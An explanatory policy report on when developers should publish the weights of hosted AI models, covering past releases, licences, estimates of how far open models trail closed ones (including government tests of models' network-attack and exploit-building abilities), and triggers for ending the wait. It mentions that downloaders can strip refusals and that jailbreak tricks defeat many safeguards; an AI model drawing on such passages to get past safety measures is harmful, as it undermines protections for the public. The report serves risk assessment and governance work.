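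Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) briefly describes the risk assessment. The company tested the model under its own Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks, and concluded that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card, the description that accompanies the download, and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

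If an outside expert found a serious mistake in the full report, Meta could correct the report but couldn't recall the model. This is why Marks wanted the disclosure to come before the weights. Meta also didn't say in its announcement what it learned from ten weeks of customers using version 1.2. It may have learned a good deal, but it justified the release with test results and extra training, neither of which required offering the model to anyone.

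Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each piece of text. Meta says it runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers, far less hardware than Kimi K3 needs. Seven outside services offered access from the first day, so people could use the model without those computers or Meta's supervision, though the services could supervise their use.

### The Muse licence

Meta published Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence but wrote a new one, the Muse Model License, for the larger model. Lambert finds in it nearly all the restrictions he has criticised in other open models:

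- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy it.
- Users must accept a list of permitted and forbidden uses.
- The terms also cover modified versions and anything the model produces, which makes it legally uncertain whether people can train other models on its output.

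The licence allows companies to use the model for their own research and internal applications. Lambert expects many people to ignore its other terms, and expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He says almost nobody complied with the similar branding rule for Llama, and no court has tested the new licence.

European law could give Meta another reason to publish. Constantin explains that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some of the documentation they would otherwise owe the regulator. A licence with a revenue limit and forbidden uses probably wouldn't qualify. Kitson adds that the exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, whatever their licence, so it is least likely to help with the most powerful models.

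### Shorter waits in China

Moonshot publishes much sooner. It launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the autumn, it waited twelve days. Both models were still the company's newest and strongest when their weights came out, so Moonshot wasn't waiting for them to become outdated.

An eleven-day wait can still be useful. The developer can find faults that appear only under heavy use, and other hosting companies can prepare to run the model. The developer is also the only seller during the first rush of interest. But a bank or a DNA manufacturer could hardly build a new defence in that time, and any misuse that takes weeks to plan or discover would come to light too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

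Moonshot has also tried to earn money from open models through its licences. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name, with the same $20 million in monthly revenue as one of the thresholds. Lambert writes that prominent developers now include revenue limits so that companies reselling access to their models must share the proceeds. If these agreements work, a developer loses less revenue by publishing early.

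Baidu, the Chinese search company, is a rare example of a developer that set a release date in advance and met it. In February 2025 it said it would publish the weights of its Ernie 4.5 series from 30 June. It launched the hosted model on 16 March, released a faster version, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, in April, and published ten Ernie 4.5 models under the Apache 2.0 licence on the promised day. Announcing the date before the model was on sale made it easy for others to plan, but it also means the date can't have depended on anything Baidu learned from the model's users.

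Alibaba made a vaguer promise that same February. Its Qwen team said it would soon open Qwen2.5-Max, then the company's largest hosted model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba still hadn't published the weights by the end of the year, although it had openly released many newer Qwen models. Like Grok 3, Qwen2.5-Max may have been forgotten because its developer had something more interesting to release. An old model attracts less attention over time, so its developer has less incentive to prepare it for publication, even though the safety case for publishing it improves.

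Neither Google nor Mistral is a clear example of a developer releasing the weights of an old flagship. Google's open models, the Gemma series, are separate from the Gemini models it sells, and smaller. Mistral had announced a new model, Mistral Large 4, by 17 October 2026 but, as Lambert noted at the time, hadn't yet released its weights, much like Kimi K3 in July.

### Two contrasting releases from OpenAI

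OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched the much stronger GPT-5. It released the model in two sizes, both trained only on text, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

The result was close to that of a delayed release. OpenAI said the larger model performed about as well on core reasoning tests as o4-mini, a small hosted model it had launched in April. People who wanted an unrestricted model of that ability got one less than four months after that launch, though o4-mini's own weights stayed closed. By publishing a new model, OpenAI could choose what to train into it and avoided revealing how it had built the commercial one. But it gave up the chance to learn from a period of supervised use before release.

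When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest of the model's four sizes, citing worries that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published the largest on 5 November.

OpenAI didn't sell access to GPT-2 during the delay, so it had no income from the model to protect. This makes its stated motive easier to believe than a similar statement from a company with paying customers. It also means that most outsiders couldn't use the largest version until its release, whereas xAI's and Meta's customers could use the hosted models throughout. The largest GPT-2 was still OpenAI's best language model when it was released, since GPT-3 didn't appear until the following year.

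### Which of these were rules?

Only xAI has described a general rule for opening its older models. It applied the rule once, late, and apparently has not applied it since. Baidu's commitment covered a single series, and Meta's covered a single version. Wang later explained which models Meta keeps closed, but not when it will open them. Moonshot waited a similar length of time before each of two releases, which suggests a habit.

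Thinking Machines published two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. It sets no dates and intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. This is closer to Marks's thinking than anything xAI or Meta has promised, but the company judges the evidence itself.

In the table, each delay runs from the day the developer first offered the model to the day it published the weights, except for GPT-2, where it runs from the announcement.

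| Model | First offered | Newer model out | Weights out | Delay | Rule or one-off choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest size | Announced 14 February 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | One-off choice, in stages |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Grok-1.5, 28 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | About 4½ months | One-off choice |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2024, as Grok 2 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 August 2025 | About 12 months | Stated general rule, applied late |
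| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | No sign of release by early December 2026 | Almost 22 months so far | Same rule, plus a promised date that xAI missed |
| Ernie 4.5 | 16 March 2025 | Ernie 4.5 Turbo, April 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 106 days | One-off promise, kept to the day |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | None | One-off choice |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Apparent habit |
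| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | One-off promise, kept late |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | None when the weights came out | 4 November 2026 | 12 days | Apparent habit |

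## How far behind the best closed models are open weights already?

During 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, which is less than the year xAI waited before publishing Grok 2.5. The estimates differ because people use different tests and measure the lag differently.

### Counting the days

The simplest method is to count the days from when a closed model first matched or beat an open model's score on a test to when the open model's weights were published. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method.

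Raschka measured the gap for releases from May 2024 to December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached in June. It was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, and 177 days behind on 3 December.

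Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026. After each release, the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a figure for it means little without a date.

This method measures how long ago closed models reached the open model's level of ability, but not how far ahead the best closed model has moved since. The best closed model on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, whose score of 368 was 31 points higher than the open model's. Nobody yet knows how long open models will take to close that gap.

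The measured lag is also sensitive to small differences in score, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model, released in January, scores 100, and its successor, released in July, scores 120. An open model released in December would be eleven months behind if it scored 100, but only five months behind if it scored 101.

Epoch AI avoids some of this by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average gap was four months. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is generous to the open models. When Epoch required the open model to have the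 higher score outright, the same data gave a gap of six months.

Mozilla's September 2026 estimate put open-weight models 4.4 months behind the best closed models. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

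### The British tests of hacking ability

These indices combine many abilities, most of them harmless. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, instead compared open and closed models on hacking. It published its first results in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

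The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking encryption. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

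The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new.

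The open models were much cheaper to run. UK AISI put the cost of one long run on a simulated network at about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek. One long Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared at equal cost rather than equal numbers of attempts. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, though, and UK AISI didn't run the open models through their developers.

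UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for that step or can't follow a long plan. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

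### One model, six gaps

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agrees with UK AISI about narrow hacking skills but reports a longer gap for the model's overall abilities. The table compares these results with others for the same model.

| What people compared | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Gap |
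|---|---|---|
| Coding, according to Z.AI | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, according to yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks, according to UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking overall, according to CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All abilities tested, according to CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
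| Attacks on simulated networks, according to UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Z.AI's own figure is, unsurprisingly, the most flattering. Developers choose which results to publish and can tune a model to well-known tests, whose questions may also be in its training data. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

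CAISI found a still larger difference with DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. The model matched closed models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek reported, but only those about eight months old on the tests CAISI had chosen before seeing the results.

CAISI combines tests using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and finds the values that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

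The individual scores suggest where the difference comes from. DeepSeek scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. DeepSeek may have been tuned to public tests, or it may be weaker at the work in the private test, which involves rewriting whole programs in another language. UK AISI's results also suggest that open models fall further behind on long tasks.

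Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may make the gap both shorter and more uneven across skills. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it helps other developers copy a leader's advances. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may also explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than one would expect from its general scores. This hypothesis is plausible, since closed models refuse many hacking requests and so produce fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't establish how much Moonshot relied on distillation.

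Most of these estimates leave out closed models that the leading companies have but the public can't use. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because Anthropic gave it to selected defenders in April 2026 and CAISI tested it. On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, it scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. The gap would be longer if it were measured from the day a company first had such a model rather than the day it went on sale.

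### Is the gap closing?

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a trend can mislead. In June, Dborin drew a line through the gaps on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. He doubted the result, so he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average gap had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count was 93 days.

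Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. In those figures, open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But there is little reason to expect the rates to continue, especially if open models advance partly by copying closed ones.

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, and others then work out how it was done and catch up. The researchers divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to match the first closed model of each era as they had in the era before. Three eras allow only two such comparisons, and the choice of models and tests for each was partly subjective.

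Other evidence is mixed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its general index to estimate an average gap of three months since January 2023. The figure for early 2026 was a month longer. For hacking, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed by July 2026. But that October, Barry compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and got a figure at the top of UK AISI's range. This makes it hard to argue that open models are steadily closing in, though it doesn't prove that the gap had widened again, because the tests were different.

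### What an average leaves out

Kimi K3 illustrates how little a general ranking reveals about a particular dangerous skill. On 17 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Six days later, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. At worst, such a flaw lets an attacker run any code they like on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

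An average can also make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs.

GLM-5.3 is stronger still. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in September that it could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. But Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Neither result shows that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos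 Preview at building attacks.

CAISI tested the closed models' abilities with their external filters switched off. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but the public gets the filtered versions, so an open model that is months behind may already be more useful to a criminal than a closed one.

The gap is wider for people without specialised hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

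## What should end the wait?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights later has to decide what will end the wait. It could be a date, a newer model of its own, a comparable model that somebody else has published, or evidence that publication would be safe enough. These rules can lead to publication dates many months apart for the same model.

The table uses Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, as an example. Anthropic has announced no plan to publish the model's weights, so the dates in the table are hypothetical, but they are based on real releases. The dates for a substitute use Raschka's comparison of overall scores, which covers only major open-weight releases, so a lesser-known model could have matched Fable 5 earlier.

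| Rule | What ends the wait | Date for Fable 5 | Days after release | If AI progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 12 months | The calendar | 9 June 2027 | 365 | Same date |
| Successor trigger, next model | Fable 5.1 | Around 1 September 2026 | 84 | Sooner |
| Successor trigger, two models | Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 153 | Sooner |
| Substitute trigger | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 4 November 2026 | 148 at most | Sooner only if open models catch up faster |
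| Substitute trigger, American models only | Weights of Amazon's Ergo | By 1 December 2026 | 175 at most | Sooner only if American open models catch up faster |
| Evidence trigger | Tests or completed defences | None | Unknown | Could be sooner or later |

### A fixed delay

With a fixed delay, the developer decides once, at the start, and anyone can check whether it released the weights on time. Defenders know their deadline, and there is little room for the red tape that worried Ngo.

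People could still disagree about when the wait starts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and a company that does this could count from the preview or from the public launch. It could also restart the wait by giving a slightly improved model a new name.

A bigger weakness is that the release date doesn't change when people learn more about the model. If testers discover in the eleventh month that it can help design a virus, a strict twelve-month delay still requires the developer to publish it a month later. If the model turns out to be harmless and five open models match it by the third month, everyone still has to wait another nine months for no benefit.

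With a fixed delay, faster progress makes the model more outdated by the time its weights are published. According to Mozilla's figures, the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 4.5 times as long after a year (2^(12/5.5)). If the length doubled every three months, they could handle tasks 16 times as long. An outdated model may still be harmful, and when progress is fast, last year's model may be far more dangerous than the best model of the year before.

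### A successor trigger

Musk's stated rule for Grok was a successor trigger, which publishes a model's weights once its successor is released. A company would probably accept this rule more readily than the others, because the company gives up the old model's weights at about the time customers lose interest in paying for it.

The launch of a newer model doesn't make the old one any safer to publish, though it is easy to observe. In the Fable 5 example, the next-model trigger ends the wait nine weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro comes out, only because Anthropic has released a slightly better model.

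The developer also decides what counts as a successor. If any stronger Anthropic model counts, the wait ended with Opus 5, before Fable 5.1 appeared. If only a new whole-number version of Fable counts, the wait hadn't ended by early December, because there was no Fable 6.

If the wait ends when a newer model replaces the old one, a company that wants to keep its weights private can delay that point in several ways. It can present the next model as a separate product line, or call it a preview for a year so that it isn't yet "fully out", to use Musk's phrase. It can also keep the old model nominally on sale, at a price nobody would pay, and say that the new one hasn't replaced it. A company that wants to publish early can announce a trivial update as a new model. Requiring two newer models would make trivial updates less useful, but a company that wants to delay could then postpone either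 launch.

A successor trigger could delay the release of a model's weights for reasons unrelated to that model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training, and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. A pause like this could delay the new model's launch, and with it the release of the previous model's weights. The trigger would also discourage a company from launching a new model, since it would then have to give the old one away. The company might keep the new model for internal use instead.

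A successor trigger shortens the wait when companies release models more often. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in half the time, the two-model trigger would have fired after 11 weeks instead of 22. But a faster release schedule is no reason to expect email companies or DNA manufacturers to prepare twice as fast.

### A substitute trigger

A substitute trigger ends the wait when people can get an equally capable model from someone else. This rule follows most directly from the idea of marginal risk. The substitute should also have open weights.

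The hard part is deciding what "equally capable" means. An overall score is much easier to find than a comparison for each dangerous ability, but relying on one can lead to the wrong conclusion.

Özcan and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which Anthropic warned that its new Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in May, scored higher overall than Opus 4 on published benchmarks. A substitute trigger based on those benchmarks would have allowed Anthropic to publish Opus 4 within weeks of the warning. The benchmarks didn't match Anthropic's own undisclosed tests, so they couldn't establish whether R1 was as good as Opus 4 at the tasks behind the warning.

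The Fable 5 example has a similar problem. The trigger fires on 4 November because of Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score, but Moonshot had reduced the hacking material in that model's training data. If this worked, people who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro got a substitute for most of what Fable 5 can do, but perhaps not for its hacking skills. Releasing Fable 5's weights could then have added a good deal of risk from hacking, which is what worries many people most.

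A developer that chooses its own comparison can pick a test that supports the release date it wants. Open models do relatively well on public benchmarks, so a company eager to publish would use those, while one that wanted to keep its weights private could insist on unpublished tests. The result also depends on how near-ties are treated, which changed Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models by two months.

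A government could also compare a model only with those from certain countries. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so a rule that ignored Chinese models would have kept Fable 5 closed for almost four more weeks. Such a rule might suit a policy meant to promote American models, but it makes little sense as a safety measure, because a criminal can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

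These problems would be smaller if an outside body chose the tests before anyone knew the results, with a separate test for each dangerous ability. The length of the wait would still depend on other companies. If open and closed models both improve faster, the gap between them in months may not change much. If AI speeds up research mainly at the leading laboratories, the gap could grow, and a substitute trigger would then lengthen the wait.

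### An evidence trigger

An evidence trigger, such as Marks's protocol, ends the wait when tests or completed defences show that publication is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds and test methods. They point to the UK institute's work on safety cases, in which a developer sets out precise claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two.

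This is the only rule that requires developers to keep a model closed because it is dangerous and lets them publish a harmless one quickly. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge how dangerous the model is.

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows what the tests can look like. For hacking, Meta starts with simple puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta treats its risk as moderate at most. This test is fairly sensitive. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would need to succeed in only about 13% of single attempts (1 − 0.25^(1/10)) to reach 75%. A model that reaches 75% in any category moves on to realistic tasks. Meta would rate it high-risk if, for example, it completed a whole attack on a company-sized network without setting off the standard alarms.

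For biology, Meta gives an example of what it would accept from a model that is dangerous without safeguards. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when people use typical tricks to get around its refusals. Those rates could be tolerable on a hosted service where the provider notices repeated attempts, but they would offer very little protection for a downloaded model, whose user can try indefinitely or remove the refusals.

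Meta takes some account of this. Before publishing weights, it plans to train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most a downloader could get out of the model. It also promises to update its published risk report when a model goes from closed to open. These are the right tests for delayed release, and much more demanding than checking that the hosted version behaved well.

An evidence trigger can fail because nobody ever certifies the model. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable for any safe form of open release, and that the safest course may be to keep them from most of the world. A company with a profitable model could make the same claim about a much less dangerous one and put off its release by repeatedly asking for another study.

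A company can also relax the standard it must meet before publishing. Meta's 2025 framework listed "Do not release" as the rule for high-risk models. The 2026 version changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", provided the mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. This may be reasonable for a hosted service, but a promise to publish only when a company's own rules allow it becomes weaker whenever the company loosens those rules.

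One useful idea comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. OpenAI can respond to such conditions while it hosts the model but not after the weights are published, so before publication an evaluator would have to ask whether any of them is likely to arise while people are still using the model. One such condition might be a new tool that makes the old model much better at hacking.

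Faster progress could cause an evidence trigger to be met earlier or later. New models might help people write filters and repair software, as Marks hoped, which would allow earlier publication. But they would also keep the few qualified testers busy, and those testers would probably leave an old model that nobody is selling until last.

### Rules that already look at rivals

No major developer has adopted a full substitute trigger for publishing its weights, but several already use similar reasoning in their safety rules. According to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider their models' risks relative to those of competitors' models. This could mean that a developer lowers its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

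OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a dangerous ability if another developer releases a system with that ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

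This clause is a poor justification for publishing weights because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective. Suppose a rival publishes a model that is good at hacking. OpenAI could loosen the filters on its own hosted model and still be the more careful of the two. If it published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards, and it would be hard to argue that OpenAI was still being more careful. OpenAI also says that releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment.

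The clause still drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). It may not last much longer, since OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still applied the existing thresholds.

Meta has moved away from the strictest kind of comparison. Its 2025 framework mainly considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in it. Once a rival had published an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own no longer uniquely enabled anything. Meta now mainly considers whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. A model can be a material factor even if another like it already exists.

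Other models still affect Meta's results, though. Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies'. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task, and Meta defines them as comparisons with a group that has only existing resources, including existing AI models. As the models available to that group improve, the measured benefit of the new one shrinks, even if it is just as dangerous. But several of Meta's hacking scenarios compare the cost or speed of an attack with what it would be without any frontier AI. Meta could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on which comparison it uses.

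Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta wanted to ensure its open versions didn't add new levels of safety risk. This also sounds like a comparison with what was already available. Meta was using the name Superintelligence Scaling Framework by October, when it published Muse Spark Open, so some of these clauses may have changed.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April. Google DeepMind lists three earlier versions going back to May 2024, so GovAI's description of the company's approach may not match the latest version in every detail.

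The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a more careful comparison. A company doesn't need independent evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know the reference model well, so it will usually be one of the company's own models or one whose weights the company has. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant tests and must not differ in other ways that could foreseeably increase the risk.

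This last condition matters for delayed release because people can do much more with downloaded weights than with a hosted model. A company couldn't easily use its hosted Fable 5, say, as proof that a published Fable 5 would be similarly safe.

Another part of the code comes closer to a substitute trigger. It requires companies to protect their models' weights from theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. Judged by overall scores, Fable 5 would have qualified for this exemption on 4 November. The exemption rests on the view that there is less reason to guard a model's weights once anyone can download better ones, though it doesn't require or encourage Anthropic to publish anything.

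### Can each release justify the next?

All these comparisons could let risk increase with each release. Each company could compare its model with the last one published and add a little more risk, which would be permanent because nobody can withdraw the weights.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel see the beginnings of this in OpenAI's gpt-oss (*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). OpenAI trained a version of the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that this version was no more dangerous than existing models, and published gpt-oss. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard a moving target and object that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. These releases show how quickly the standard of comparison can change, though they don't establish that either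 company used gpt-oss as its justification.

A strict substitute trigger wouldn't cause a ratchet by itself. If developers may publish only models that are no better than existing open ones at any dangerous task, their releases can't make open models more capable at those tasks. That happens only when somebody publishes without following the rule, or when the rule is looser than it looks.

Comparing an open model with closed ones can loosen the test for ending the wait. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models. If a company may publish weights because a rival offers the same ability on a filtered service, it can give people an unfiltered version of something they could previously use only under supervision. The next company can then cite those weights as an open substitute for its own model.

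Allowing for uncertainty in test scores can have the same effect. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test, and testers can't reliably tell two models apart unless their scores differ by at least five points. A developer publishes a model that scores 54, because it isn't significantly better. The next developer compares its model with that one and publishes at 58. After five such releases, the best open model scores 70, even though every developer followed the rule.

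The obvious remedy is to keep comparing with the original 50. OpenAI does something similar in its framework, where it asks whether a model would give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays the same however many models other companies publish.

A fixed comparison goes out of date. If a dozen downloadable models already give novices more help than they could get in 2021, a company that uses 2021 as its baseline might have to withhold a thirteenth that adds nothing. OpenAI deals with this by considering other companies' models at a later stage, when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. This is sensible for a single decision, but it means the standard again shifts as other companies release models.

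Ideally, somebody would track both how much a new model adds to what people can already download and how much all downloadable models together have added since a fixed year. A developer can estimate what its own model adds, but it has little reason to limit a release because of the combined total, so a government institute would probably have to set a ceiling on that total.

### Combining the rules

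The rules fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. One possibility is a minimum delay followed by a test for each dangerous ability. An ability passes when adequate open substitutes exist or when outside evaluators accept that the defences are good enough, whichever happens first. The developer publishes when the minimum delay is over and every ability has passed:

publication date = max(M, min(S₁, E₁), min(S₂, E₂), …)

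M is the date the minimum delay ends. For each ability, S is the date it passes on substitutes, and E is the date it passes on evidence.

Suppose the minimum wait is six months. An open model matches the developer's model at hacking in month ten, before the planned software repairs would be finished in month fourteen, so the condition for hacking is met in month ten. The condition for viruses is met in month sixteen, when evaluators approve the screening of DNA orders, because nobody publishes a model that knows as much about viruses until month twenty. The developer publishes the weights in month sixteen, when both conditions have been met.

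The minimum delay leaves time to discover misuse that develops slowly and prevents a lucky benchmark score from ending the wait after two weeks. A six-month minimum would have kept Fable 5's weights closed until at least 9 December 2026, whatever Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in November. A minimum delay wouldn't solve the problem of evaluators who never approve anything.

A deadline with a veto prevents an official who would rather not decide from keeping a model closed by doing nothing. The developer publishes after twelve months, for example, unless a named authority objects. To object, the authority must say which ability concerns it and what result would satisfy it. The veto expires after six months unless the authority gives reasons for renewing it.

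But under a veto, an overworked office could let a dangerous model out by missing a deadline, and the release could not be undone. The veto is therefore better suited to phishing and similar harms. If a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, publication should require explicit approval. A model with both kinds of ability would also need that approval, since all its abilities are in the same weights.

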